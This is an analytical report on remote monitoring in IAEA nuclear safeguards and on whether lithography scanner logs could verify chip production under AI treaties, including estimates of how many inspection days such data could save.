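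Such a reserve is less useful in a war zone, where an inspectorate can't safely send people however many it employs. Instruments are most useful there because they can keep recording when people have to leave. But war also threatens power, communications and the instruments, so visits and data may stop at the same time. In Ukraine, local storage offered some protection against a broken link, but it would offer none if a bomb destroyed the camera.

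Refusal differs from other interruptions because the state can stop both inspectors and data. Iran ended the IAEA's regular access to recordings in February 2021 but let inspectors keep visiting its declared enrichment plants for more than four years. If the agency had relied on recordings alone, it could have lost track of Iran's uranium stock in 2021 instead of 2025.

This is the strongest evidence from the three cases against giving up routine visits. It does not prove that states are generally more willing to admit people than to share data, because Iran's safeguards agreement required it to admit inspectors to declared facilities, while Iran regarded the extra monitoring under the 2015 deal as voluntary. A treaty that made data transmission equally binding might have been harder to abandon piece by piece.

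When a camera stops sending data, an inspectorate may be unable to tell remotely whether a cable broke or an official unplugged it. The inspectorate therefore needs the right to visit soon after an unexplained outage, and enough staff to do so. If the state refuses the visit, it shows that it is unwilling to let inspectors check the cause.

Danger and a state's refusal can also keep inspectors out at the same time. Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that Grossi had found no technical reason to keep inspectors out, as Murphy reported. Their position is not neutral, since the United States had bombed the sites.

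The pattern of access suggests that danger only partly explains why inspectors were kept out. In the spring of 2026, attacks damaged a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, yet Iran admitted inspectors there in June. The IAEA listed ten other declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks had left unaffected, and inspectors had no access to any of them during that reporting period. Some may have become more dangerous after the 2026 attacks, and Iran may have seen less risk in showing inspectors a power reactor.

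None of these cases shows how an inspectorate would cope if it had already given up most of its visits. In 2020 the IAEA had its full staff, extra money for flights and the cooperation of most governments. Many plants had also suspended routine work, so there was less activity to check. In Ukraine the government wanted the monitoring to continue, while a foreign army controlled two of the sites. Iran had been in a long dispute with the IAEA over undeclared nuclear material before it withheld the recordings. The pandemic is the closest of the three to an ordinary interruption, and it left inspectors a backlog that a much smaller staff would have taken longer to clear.

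## Inspection tasks that still need someone on site

Even with perfect data links, an inspectorate would still have to send people to nuclear sites. Sending data remotely replaces the collection and review of recordings during an inspection, but inspectors also handle material, walk through buildings and examine equipment. The IAEA (2014) said in its explanation of state-by-state inspection planning that checking accounts of nuclear material in the field would remain at the core of safeguards.

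### How a data link changes each task

This table shows how the main tasks are affected when the IAEA adds a data link to instruments that already record unattended. "Shortened" means that an inspector still has to do part of the work on site.

| Task | Effect of the link | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting recordings | Removed | Files reach headquarters or a regional office without a visit |
| Checking that equipment works | Shortened | Status data reveal many faults, but someone has to look for tampering and blocked views |
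| Verifying electronic seals | Shortened | The seal can transmit its record, but someone has to attach it and examine the container |
| Verifying other seals | Unchanged | An inspector has to be at the seal |
| Physical inventory verification | Slightly shortened | Staff can review recordings beforehand, but inspectors still count and measure |
| Measuring material | Removed at some fixed instruments, otherwise unchanged | An instrument measures only what passes it |
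| Taking samples | Unchanged | A laboratory needs material from an item that inspectors chose |
| Checking the building's design | Unchanged | An operator could alter parts of the building that no instrument covers |
| Visiting undeclared areas | Unchanged | The IAEA has no instruments there |
| Installing and repairing equipment | Unchanged or increased | The link adds hardware, although early warning can prevent some failures |
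| Investigating anomalies | Shortened if other data explain the alarm, otherwise unchanged or increased | Some causes are visible only on site |

Remote monitoring completely eliminates only one task, collecting recordings, but that can make a whole visit unnecessary if inspectors had no other reason to come. Inspectors used to travel to a Slovak nuclear plant every three months to fetch camera pictures and seal data, according to UN News (2005). Other savings, such as not having to watch a refuelling, come from unattended recording and don't require sending data off site.

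Remote monitoring changes little about the annual inventory, because cameras and seals help confirm that earlier findings still hold but don't produce new ones. If the original measurement was wrong, an intact seal does not correct it.

Fixed instruments can take over some measurements. The United States has given the IAEA a system that determines the enrichment and uranium-235 content of cylinders at enrichment plants with no inspector present. Sampling is harder to automate, because someone has to make sure the sample comes from the chosen item. The IAEA analyses some uranium samples at the plant, so they don't have to be shipped, but an inspector still has to visit. It has also authorised a partly autonomous robot to examine spent fuel in ponds. The robot reduces inspectors' time beside the pond and their radiation exposure, but they still have to travel to the site.

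Design checks can begin before a plant has any nuclear material. At Japan's large plutonium-fuel plant, inspectors are checking the main building during construction, when pipes and openings are easier to see. The IAEA relies particularly on complementary access, along with analysis at headquarters, to look for undeclared steps towards a weapon.

### Blind spots, deception and alarms

A sensor covers only the place where the IAEA installed it. A camera above the main exit of a fuel store does not show a second exit behind the camera. The IAEA can add a camera there only if it knows about that exit. Remote monitoring therefore depends on someone having checked the facility's design in person.

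A sensor can also give an accurate reading of a staged scene. If an operator replaced a canister of plutonium with another neutron source of the same strength, a simple neutron counter would register no change. The IAEA can make this harder by combining instruments, since a decoy that emits the right number of neutrons may have the wrong weight or emit the wrong gamma rays.

A sensor alarm may have a harmless cause. If a hall goes dark, a reviewer can look at another camera or ask the operator whether the lights failed. Kikuchi and colleagues quote an IAEA recommendation in which transmitted data was expected to resolve some inconclusive results quickly, even immediately. But they write that if instrument readings at Tokai don't match the operator's declaration, the IAEA must act at once to verify the material in that part of the site.

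An inspector may also find evidence that no data link could provide. In September 2021, Iran let inspectors see four cameras at a centrifuge workshop after apparent sabotage. One had been destroyed, and they noticed that its recording unit and storage medium were missing from the remains, as Bloomberg (2021) reported.

Alarms can use up some of the inspection days that a link saves. Inspectors usually discover an anomaly at an unlinked site when they are already there, but a link may let staff in Vienna discover it weeks earlier, and they then have to send someone specially. If each of the 165 facilities connected in 2023 had one alarm a year that required a one-day visit by one inspector, those visits would take 165 PDIs, or about two-fifths of the roughly 420 that the links would save at the 2010 rate, though the IAEA would get an earlier answer about each anomaly.

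### Why the IAEA keeps random inspections

Random inspections make it riskier to deceive a sensor. If inspectors came only on fixed dates, an operator could hang a photograph in front of a camera and take it down the day before each visit. Suppose they instead came on six random days out of a year's 240 working days, and would notice the photograph if it were there. They would have a 2.5% chance of catching a deception that lasted one day, and about an 83% chance of catching one that lasted 60 days. With two inspectors at each visit, the six visits would take 12 PDIs a year.

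Random visits therefore work well against long deceptions but poorly against brief ones. Continuous monitoring helps with the brief ones, because an operator who moves material in a single afternoon still has to get it past the instruments. The risk of a visit may also deter an operator who would accept a 2.5% chance of a minor penalty but not the same chance of being exposed as a state seeking nuclear weapons.

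During random inspections at the Joyo and Monju reactors in Japan, inspectors check fuel shipments, look for undeclared activities and compare the site with the information the operator sent in advance. They also confirm that nobody has tampered with the monitoring devices. The IAEA cannot do this last check entirely from Vienna, because it would be relying on data from the devices it was checking.

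IAEA guidelines from 2002 listed detection and deterrence as one objective of unannounced and short-notice inspections. Kikuchi and colleagues point out that reducing the checks on declared material was not an objective. Random inspections did reduce person-days of inspection at Tokai, but an inspectorate that dropped random inspections because its data links worked well would lose the deterrent.

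### Seals read remotely and seals checked in place

Inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, according to the IAEA. If each check took five minutes, the total would be 2,325 hours, or about 290 eight-hour days. A new type of seal can reduce this work in different ways, depending on where the seals are checked.

The IAEA's traditional metal seal has no electronics, and an inspector has to remove it so that staff at headquarters can examine it. The IAEA is gradually replacing it with the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, which inspectors can check in place. They have fewer seals to send back, but they still have to travel to the site.

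The idea of checking seals in place dates back at least to the 1970s, when the IAEA was developing a seal made from a bundle of optical fibres. Light passing through each bundle formed a unique pattern of spots, which an inspector could photograph and compare with an earlier picture. The agency also had a prototype electronic seal that displayed a changing code. The operator could read the code, but only the inspector knew the correct sequence.

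Modern electronic seals record when someone opens them and can send that record over a data link. The latest model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. The IAEA finished designing a wireless version in 2024, which could be easier to install where cables would get in the way.

| | Passive seal checked in place | Electronic seal with a data link |
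|---|---|---|
| When the IAEA learns of an opening | At the next visit | Soon after it happens |
| Time of the opening | Unknown, between two visits | Recorded |
| Power and communications | None | Both |
| Visit needed for each check | Yes | No |
| Best use | Items that stay closed for years | Items that need frequent checks |

Remotely read seals save the most effort where inspectors would otherwise return every month or quarter. If inspectors have to visit for the annual inventory anyway, a passive seal checked on that trip may be cheaper. With either type of seal, inspectors also have to examine the container itself, because someone could cut through the wall and leave the seal intact.

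### Laser checks at spent fuel stores

Laser mapping, one of two laser systems used at spent fuel stores, scans a cask in fine detail. Inspectors can compare later scans with the first to confirm that the cask is the same one and still closed. The IAEA used it on dry-storage casks in Canada in 2024 and tested it in Romania. Inspectors have fewer seals to attach and replace, but someone still has to bring the scanner to the cask.

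A laser curtain sweeps beams across the boundary around a group of casks and detects anything that crosses it. The IAEA regards this as an efficient alternative to sealing each cask, and had installed curtains at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024.

In a store of 180 casks with one seal each, checking every seal for five minutes would take 15 hours, or about two PDIs per visit. A curtain could remove that work as long as nobody crossed it. But an unexplained crossing may cast doubt on all 180 casks, rather than the one affected by a broken seal. Inspectors might then have to check every cask the intruder could have reached, unless camera footage explained the crossing.

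Curtains are therefore most useful in full stores with little activity. At a Canadian station that adds casks every week, each delivery would cross the boundary and someone would have to account for it. Laser mapping avoids this problem because it checks each cask separately.

### What 99.9% availability leaves out

The availability of the IAEA's field equipment exceeded 99.9% in the year to June 2025. The agency attributed this partly to spare components that take over when others fail and partly to preventive maintenance, so keeping availability this high depends on technicians continuing to visit. That year, technicians also nearly finished replacing older cameras that were reaching the end of their lives.

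The availability figure depends on the number of failures per use. If each of 1,400 cameras counted as one use a year, 99.9% availability would allow only one failure a year among them, but the IAEA's definition does not specify what counts as a use. The definition also does not account for how long a failure lasts, so an hour without pictures would count the same as a month. A system with two cameras might also count as available when only one works.

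The availability figure also leaves out problems that matter to an inspector but are not equipment failures. A parked crane can block the view of a working camera, and a failed data link can delay a complete record past the timeliness goal. High availability means fewer repair trips, but it does not show that the IAEA can replace inspections with remote monitoring.

### Camera blackouts and the 2005 warning

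The main public criticism of the IAEA's unattended cameras comes from Henry Sokolski, who heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US research organisation. Sokolski (2007) told the US Senate in *Falling Behind* that at most facilities the IAEA did not know from day to day whether its cameras and monitors were on. Over six years it had learned of at least 12 blackouts of more than 30 hours each. It discovered them only when inspectors came to download the recordings, as they had to every 90 days. During a blackout, Sokolski argued, a state could replace entire fuel rods with dummies.

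Sokolski later described the source as an internal audit in *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, a set of slides from 2025. But the endnotes to the book version (Sokolski 2008, in *Falling Behind*) cite an IAEA "User Requirements Document" of 6 May 2005 by Whichello and three colleagues, titled *A Secure Global Communications Network for IAEA Safeguards and IEC Applications*. Such a document sets out what a planned system must do, so its writers had reason to emphasise the weaknesses of the existing arrangement, although that does not make the count of blackouts wrong.

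Twelve blackouts are few for an agency with hundreds of cameras. If the IAEA had 500 cameras and each blackout affected one of them for 40 hours, the cameras would have been off for about 0.002% of the six years, so availability would have been well above 99.9% even by this stricter measure. But high average availability gives little assurance if a state can choose when a blackout happens. The 12 cases do not establish that any state did so, or that anyone moved fuel while a camera was off.

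The delay is the stronger part of the criticism. If a camera failed the day after a visit, the IAEA might not find out for almost three months, and three months is the timeliness goal for spent fuel. Sokolski also warned that integrated safeguards could extend the interval between downloads to a year. The criticism applies to unattended instruments without data links, and Sokolski proposed connecting more of them and hiring more inspectors.

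The IAEA had already begun to test that remedy. In April 2005 it started a satellite trial at the Mochovce plant in Slovakia, where cameras took a picture every five minutes and the IAEA downloaded the pictures daily. The system could also send alarms and live video, according to *Security at nuclear plant improved by satellite telecommunications* (2005), published by the European Space Agency, which supported the trial. A 30-hour blackout would have left 360 pictures missing, and staff in Vienna could have noticed the gap within about a day. They could not have recovered the pictures, so an inspector might still have had to check the fuel.

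Progress since then has been slow. In January 2006, IAEA staff told Sokolski that about a third of the facilities with unattended sensors had near-real-time links, almost all of them in countries that posed little risk. In 2014, about 30% of the IAEA's cameras and unattended monitoring systems transmitted data. The first figure counts facilities and the second counts systems, but together they suggest that the number of links had grown little faster than the amount of equipment. The IAEA counted 137 connected facilities in 2018, and the number had risen to 165 by 2023. At sites without a link, the IAEA may still learn of a blackout only at the next visit.

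## What lithography scanners record and transmit

Most advanced scanners have a data link to their manufacturer, which many IAEA cameras still lack. The manufacturer uses the link to diagnose faults, because a stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's *Customer support*. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV scanners, which use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest layers of advanced chips. It also makes most of the world's DUV scanners, which use deep-ultraviolet light to print the other layers. Almost all the public evidence about scanner data concerns ASML, and practice at the Japanese makers Nikon and Canon may differ.

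### What the machine records

A scanner keeps an event log of what its parts do and which faults occur. In *Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis*, Li and van Leeuwen (2022) studied logs from 12 lithography machines to detect faults in the robots that carry wafers in and out. Each entry gave the machine, an event code, its severity, a description and the time to the second. Each log contained between about 23,000 and 107,000 entries, with 215 to 437 different codes. A standard method found the fault in only 5 of the 12 machines when it used every code, but in 11 when it used 40 selected codes. An inspectorate would also have to pick out the few relevant entries, and would probably need the manufacturer's help to do so.

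The scanner also measures the wafers. ASML's DUV immersion scanners, which have a layer of water between lens and wafer, handle two wafers at once (Berghuis, 2017, *Categorical based feature modeling on a zero inflated performance measure*). While exposing one, the scanner maps the height of the other and checks it for contamination. It then calculates how to raise and tilt the wafer for each small field it exposes. It also measures alignment marks so that each layer lines up with the one below. It measures only as many marks as it has time for while exposing the previous wafer, according to MathWorks' *ASML Develops Virtual Metrology Technology for Semiconductor Manufacturing with Machine Learning*.

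Some of these measurements remain available after the wafer has left. Van den Ende (2022) of ASML presented a monitoring tool for DUV scanners that combines contamination data from several wafers into one map. EUV machines produce more data. ASML (2023) reported that one machine produces about 4.5 terabytes a day, from equipment that includes some 1,500 sensors.

The public documents don't describe the exact record a scanner makes of each exposure, but the scanner needs instructions on which fields to expose on each wafer and in what order. It gets these from a recipe, a file that sets out how to print a particular layer. ASML stated in its 2025 annual report that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High NA, its newest type of EUV scanner. That figure may have come from machine logs or from the customers themselves, so it is reasonable to infer, but not established, that ASML can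 read a wafer count from each connected machine.

Part changes are harder to track. On ASML's dry DUV scanners, an older type without the water layer, customers may replace the wafer table, which holds the wafer, with one from another supplier. They may also skip ASML's standard procedure afterwards. *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems* (Nijenhuis, 2025) reports that this often leaves ASML unable to detect the swap. Software versions are probably easier to track, because ASML delivers patches over the data link, and by 2017 it had the model and settings of 241 DUV immersion scanners in a database.

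A log can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Process Mining Applied to the Test Process of Wafer Steppers in ASML*, Rozinat, de Jong and colleagues analysed almost 155,000 log events from tests of 24 scanners in ASML's factory. The logs recorded when each software test started and ended, but manual assembly and calibration appeared as idle time. ASML also uses event logs to classify what machines at customers' sites were doing, and these classifications affect its contracts with customers. *Data Science Internship*, an ASML job advert for a post starting in September 2026, says staff still have to correct the classifications by hand, partly because operators write their intentions in logbooks that the event log does not include. Another ASML advert, *Business Engineering*, mentions timestamp gaps and inconsistent logging in repair data from the factory that builds its EUV machines.

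### What reaches the manufacturer

Since 2005, ASML has used a service called secureWISE to connect remotely to its machines. Gerhardt (2025) says in *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* that the service supports all ASML equipment, so the basic connection is the same for EUV and DUV. ASML's engineers can download files on demand or on a schedule, monitor performance around the clock and view the operator's screen. They can control the screen only if the operator approves. PDF Solutions, which sells the service, states in its *secureWISE Data Sheet* that secureWISE connects nearly all factories that process 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for advanced chips.

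Manufacturers can collect log files daily from all their machines worldwide, according to PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment*. TU Eindhoven's *Visual Analysis of equipment failure patterns at ASML* describes a student project that used logs from thousands of machines in the field. ASML uses these logs to diagnose failures in near real time. By these measures, the commercial system already delivers data faster than the IAEA did when it collected recordings on quarterly visits.

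But the factory controls which data leave the site. A security device at each site lets the factory's administrators decide who can access each machine and which files they can download. Factories use it to protect their recipes and process data, so those probably stay on site unless a fault requires ASML's help. A factory can also automatically move files off a scanner and erase the originals to keep the disk from filling up, so an inspectorate could not count on finding old logs on the machine.

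ASML's records have had gaps too. Berghuis found a year of error data from customers' DUV immersion scanners, but the data on rejected wafers were too inconsistent to use. The error data also had entries only when something went wrong, so a day without entries could mean the scanner ran perfectly or nobody switched it on.

ASML may have more influence over EUV machines. In 2024, anonymous sources said ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan, according to Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment if China invades Taiwan*. It would reportedly do this through the software updates that the machines need during maintenance. ASML declined to comment to TNW (2024). If the reports are right, a factory could still cut the remote connection, but it could not easily keep the machines running for long without ASML.

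### Which treaty questions the data could answer

An inspectorate could use scanner data to check several parts of a declaration, though each check leaves something open.

| Question | Useful data | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is the declared scanner present? | Machine number, regular contact, its usual pattern of measurements | Whether the data come from that machine and that building |
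| Did it run? | Times of events, wafer movements | Whether a quiet period was idleness, manual work or a missing log |
| How many wafers did it expose? | Exposures and wafer movements | How many were test wafers or repeats |
| Does output match the declaration? | Exposures for each recipe | How many exposures each wafer needed, and which chips worked |
| Is there an undeclared scanner? | None | Everything |

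Each wafer passes through scanners many times, so the number of exposures exceeds the number of finished wafers. If a factory declares 1,000 finished wafers a week and 20 EUV passes for each, its EUV scanners should log about 20,000 wafer passes. If they log 23,000, the extra 3,000 passes might come from test wafers and repeats of faulty layers, or from 150 undeclared wafers. At 60 large AI chips per wafer, 150 wafers would yield 9,000 chips, before rejects.

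The factory could also hide the extra wafers by declaring 23 passes per wafer, which would make the logs match the declaration exactly. To catch this, inspectors would need to learn the real production process, perhaps by having a laboratory examine a finished wafer. DUV logs would also help. If each wafer also needs 50 DUV passes, the 150 hidden wafers would add 7,500 DUV passes that the factory would have to explain. Inspectors would need to monitor DUV scanners anyway, because manufacturers can replace one EUV exposure with several DUV exposures.

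The field layout might indicate what kind of chip a factory was making, because the largest AI processors take up almost a whole field, while several phone chips fit into one. But the layout would not distinguish an AI processor from another chip of the same size. To do that, an inspectorate would need to identify the mask, which is among the factory's most closely guarded secrets.

None of this data would reveal an undeclared scanner, because a machine that isn't connected sends nothing. A shortfall in recorded exposures might give an indirect clue. If a factory ships 1,000 wafers but its declared scanners made only enough exposures for 800, some of the work happened elsewhere. A secret factory with its own scanners and customers would leave no such discrepancy. The manufacturer's sales and service records would be a better place to start looking, though they may not show resales of refurbished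 machines.

### The nuclear proposal to use operating data

The IAEA seals and authenticates its own instruments because an operator may want to deceive it. ASML and its customers both want the scanner to work, so they didn't design their link to guard against deception. Gerhardt lists encryption, integrity and authenticity among ASML's requirements, but these protect data in transit from the factory and don't prevent the factory from changing a log before sending it. A treaty party might also distrust ASML, which writes the scanner's software and answers to the Dutch government.

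The closest nuclear parallel is a proposal to monitor CANDU reactors through the data that operators use to run them. In *Operational Transparency*, Whitlock and Trask, who worked for the company that designed the reactors, pointed out that the IAEA already had access to such data but used them only to investigate anomalies. They wanted the IAEA to continuously receive the operators' data on neutrons in the core, pressures, temperatures, and the position of the machines that load fuel. IAEA software, at the plant or in Vienna, would reduce hundreds of signals to fewer than ten indicators. If an indicator showed a significant departure from normal operation, a person would investigate.

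Whitlock and Trask recognised that the main difficulty was trusting data from the operator's own sensors. They proposed comparing different signals. The pattern of neutrons in the core indicates which fuel the operator is likely to replace next, and software could compare this prediction with the fuelling machine's movements and with readings from the monitors that detect used fuel leaving the core. An operator who falsified one signal would have to falsify the others to match. They also proposed adding a distinctive signature to each signal at its source and varying that signature in real time, so that nobody could substitute an old recording.

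A scanner allows similar comparisons. It should measure as many wafers as it exposes, and the robots should move each of them in and out. ASML also sells separate machines that measure the printed pattern and send the scanner corrections for individual wafers, so a second machine has a record of some of the same wafers.

Whitlock and Trask considered processing data on site and sending only a reduced set to Vienna, which could also help protect trade secrets. ASML gives a rate of 230 wafers an hour for one current EUV model, so a scanner running without a break would expose 5,520 wafers a day. At 100 fields per wafer and 50 bytes per field, the day's exposure record would take up less than 30 megabytes. The inspectorate could ignore nearly all of the 4.5 terabytes, including most of what a factory would want to keep secret.

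The comparison with CANDU is encouraging only in showing that safeguards experts considered operating data worth using. The CANDU proposal was a concept that still needed a prototype, and its example depended partly on monitors that count fuel for the IAEA. Whitlock and Trask also expected the relationships among hundreds of signals to be difficult to mimic, but that is less reassuring for scanners because the manufacturer has software that can simulate them.

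### How a log could mislead, and possible remedies

The simplest way to hide production is to disconnect the scanner and blame a fault. PDF Solutions reports 99.904% availability for its secureWISE server, or about eight and a half hours of downtime a year. In that time a fast EUV scanner could make roughly 1,900 wafer passes, which would complete fewer than 100 wafers if each needed 20 passes. Ordinary server outages would therefore hide little production, but an operator could cause longer outages at the factory.

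A signed record on the machine would remove most of this problem. Each entry would carry a running number and a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone deleted entry 5,001, the code in entry 5,002 would no longer match. The inspectorate could collect the complete record once the link was restored. The record would not help if the operator could run the scanner with the recorder switched off. Engineers could make the scanner stop whenever the recorder stopped, but factories would resist a device whose failure could cost them thousands of euros a minute.

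An operator might move a scanner to a secret site and keep sending last month's logs from the old site. To guard against such replays, the inspectorate could send a random number and require the recorder to include it in its next signed entry. This would prove that the recorder was working at that moment, but not that the scanner was, because the operator could feed old measurements into the recorder.

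Newly invented data would be harder to detect than reused old data. ASML has a simulator, based on its real scanner software, that can imitate all of its machines in a factory. ASML uses it to test software, and there is no sign that anyone has used it to deceive, but realistic-looking data do not prove that a real machine produced them. A physical test would be stronger. The inspectorate could leave a sealed set of reference wafers at the factory and, at random times, have the scanner measure one whose marks only the inspectorate knew. To pass, the operator would need a machine capable of measuring the wafer, although not necessarily the declared one.

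Altered software could make the signatures unreliable as evidence of a complete log. If a modified program left every tenth wafer out of its reports, the recorder would put a valid signature on an incomplete log. To detect such changes, a security chip could calculate a code from the installed software each time the scanner started, and the inspectorate could compare it with the code of an approved version. Reviewers would have to examine every update before approving it, and the manufacturer would have to allow this. Older machines may not be able to run such checks. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, reports that many legacy systems lack the processing power or memory for modern security tools. This limitation matters less for AI chips, because the oldest scanners can't print the chips' finest layers.

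Commercial pressure may produce some of the necessary features anyway. Factories increasingly expect equipment makers to show that a machine remains secure throughout its life, according to SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof*. But an inspectorate would need protection against the factory itself, and these features would protect the factory against outsiders and suppliers.

An operator might also swap a module, for example by moving the recorder to another scanner or replacing a sensor with one that undercounts. Seals would show that someone had opened the cabinets, and each module could carry its own signing key. Service engineers have to open scanners regularly, so an inspector would need to attend or replace the seals afterwards. The wafer table research shows that software might detect some swaps without a seal. Nijenhuis used measurements that did not depend on the customer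 following ASML's procedure, and the resulting model clearly outperformed ASML's existing rules. Its accuracy was difficult to establish because there were only 64 confirmed swaps to learn from, so such a model could help inspectors decide where to look but could not prove cheating.

An instrument owned by the inspectorate would address most of these cases. A sealed sensor at the opening where wafers enter could count them regardless of what the scanner's software reported. Inspectors would then use the log only to interpret the sensor's counts, by checking which recipe was running, how many fields the scanner exposed, and why it stopped for several hours. An operator could still bypass the sensor by making another opening in the machine, so someone would have to inspect the installation.

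Electricity use offers another check, but a rough one. ASML says the energy an EUV scanner uses per wafer pass has fallen by 57% since 2018. Inspectors who applied the 2018 figure to a current machine would estimate 43 passes for every 100 that took place. They would have to recalibrate after every upgrade, and even then a power meter would be better at showing whether a scanner was running than at counting wafers.

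### Proposals for monitoring chip factories

Proposals for AI treaties have so far put more emphasis on monitoring factories than on collecting data from their machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests continuous monitoring by inspectors and cameras, along with interviews with employees, partly to check that a factory's capacity matches its declared capacity and that it makes nothing without authorisation. The paper doesn't name scanner logs among the methods for this, but they would be directly relevant to the capacity check. It also proposes that firms document every transfer of chips and components, which would help establish where the chips went, which scanner data can't show.

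Two earlier papers described similar ideas. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposed inspecting factories to determine the number and kind of chips they made, with continuous monitoring as an option. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) came closer to using scanner data. It outlined a hypothetical system in which factories would account for their chip-making machines as well as their chips, and instruments would monitor the production line. The system also included separate inspections to look for undeclared machines, which the logs of declared scanners would not reveal.

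*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a rule for AI chips in data centres that could also apply to scanners. If the available methods can't give enough assurance about how the chips are used, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors or approved instruments must keep verifying that they stay off. It would be much easier to verify remotely that a scanner is off than to verify its output. A sealed power meter and a seal on the wafer entrance could show that the machine had not been used, without access to its logs or recipes.

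## How much inspection effort scanner data could save

No inspectorate yet checks lithography scanners under an international agreement, so nobody can measure how many inspection days scanner data would save. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only three included inspections of chip factories. Any figure is therefore an estimate that depends on how inspectors would otherwise spend their time and which data they would trust.

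### A formula for the net saving

The estimate combines four quantities:

*S = B × v × t − M*

*B* is the number of person-days a year that inspectors would spend on site without scanner data. A share *v* of those days goes to work that data could replace, such as counting wafers. The verifier, meaning the inspectorate or government doing the checking, trusts the data to replace only a fraction *t* of that work. *M* is the number of extra days a year that people spend on site servicing the equipment that supplies the data. *S* is the net saving.

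Unlike the IAEA's person-days of inspection (PDI), these person-days include technicians' work, so the estimate can take account of *M*.

The three cases below all assume a *B* of 1,000, but how much inspection this allows at each factory depends on how many factories an agreement covers. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the chip manufacturers TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern factories. If an agreement covered 80 factories, 1,000 days would allow about 12 days at each. A narrower agreement might cover only the factories that make most AI chips. There are probably two or three of these, according to the notes to a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*. If there were two, 1,000 days would keep two inspectors at each on every working day.

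### Three cases

| Case | *v* | *t* | Days replaced | Servicing days | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.25 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.75 | 300 | 50 | 250 |
| High | 0.75 | 1 | 750 | 50 | 700 |

In the low case, inspectors spend 800 of their 1,000 days on work that data can't replace, such as searching buildings. Data could replace the other 200 days, but the verifier accepts it in place of only 50, and servicing takes up those 50 days, so there is no net saving.

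This could happen if chip factories released very little data. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) considered a uranium enrichment plant that would send the International Atomic Energy Agency a coloured status light each day and the inspection data less often. Green would mean that everything was normal, and red would mean that inspectors could no longer verify any of the material. The light would protect the plant's secrets, but it would not let inspectors confirm that the instruments had worked properly.

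In the middle case, factories release signed exposure counts, and the verifier compares them with readings from its own sealed sensor at the opening where wafers enter the scanner. Inspectors still do in person a quarter of the work that remote monitoring could replace, at times the factory can't predict.

How far a verifier trusts data is partly a choice. Boyer and colleagues calculated that inspectors at a large enrichment plant would need 356 laboratory samples a year under the standard approach, but 58 with a system that combined the operator's scales with an enrichment monitor. They would need only 11 if the IAEA accepted a 10% chance, instead of 50%, of detecting small errors in the declared figures, on the grounds that the instruments would monitor all the material. The same equipment would therefore replace 84% or 97% of the samples, depending on which chance of detection the IAEA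 accepted. Even with 11 samples, inspectors would make four to seven unannounced visits a year to collect them, check for tampering and service the instruments. Boyer and colleagues left open whether the system would reduce inspection effort in practice.

The high case assumes that routine watching takes up three-quarters of inspectors' time, which would be true only if they were at the factory more or less continuously, an option in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. It also assumes complete trust (*t* = 1), which means that inspectors never repeat the replaced work themselves and so lose the random checks that deter tampering. The high case is most plausible for scanners that have to stay switched off, because a seal and a power meter could replace nearly all the watching.

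Starting from the middle case, raising *t* to 1 would save another 100 days, and raising *v* to 0.5 would save another 75. Halving the 50 servicing days would save only 25, and 50 may already be too few. In 2014, IAEA technicians spent roughly 250 calendar days in the field on systems that transmitted data. The agency had about 280 of these systems in 2012. If their trips included as much travel as inspectors' trips, each system needed about half a day of work on site per year. At that rate, 50 days would cover about 100 sensors.

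An agreement could easily involve more machines than that. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) puts China's fleet of DUV scanners alone at several hundred. With 250 scanners and one sensor on each, servicing would take about 130 days. The saving in the middle case would fall to 170 days, and in the low case servicing would take 80 days more than the data links saved. Servicing days depend on the number of sensors, so data links are least worthwhile where inspectors would make few visits anyway. If *B* were 200 instead of 1,000 and servicing still took the original 50 days, the middle case would replace 60 days and save only 10.

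### Comparison with the nuclear figures

The nuclear savings of 5%, 20% and 30% are in PDI, so they can be compared with the days replaced before subtracting *M*. The days replaced are 5%, 30% and 75% of the baseline in the low, middle and high cases. The low case matches the 5% forecast for integrated safeguards, but saves nothing once servicing is counted. The middle case matches the 30% reduction for national inspectors at Tokai.

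These matches do not support the scanner estimates, because the inputs are illustrative. The 5% and 20% figures are forecasts about new inspection rules, and the 30% at Tokai had several causes. The best nuclear estimate for data links alone is the IAEA's saving of just under 4% in 2010, when most facilities had no link. The only nuclear figure close to the high case is the planned cut of about three-quarters at the Tokai fuel plant.

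### Advantages of scanners over nuclear plants

Scanners already contain the sensors that an inspectorate would otherwise have to buy and install. The inspectorate could copy their output with a device like the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), which Sandia National Laboratories developed with the European Commission. EDAS is a box on the cable between an operator's instrument and computer. It copies every byte, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to inspectors. Thomas (2016), in *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*, recommends EDAS where a separate instrument would cost too much or would not fit.

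Sandia's test software sent data to EDAS at up to 115,200 bits a second. At the top rate, that would be about 1.2 gigabytes a day, or about 40 times the size of a scanner's daily exposure record. A simple device could therefore handle the data that inspectors need most, if engineers can find a cable inside the scanner that carries that data.

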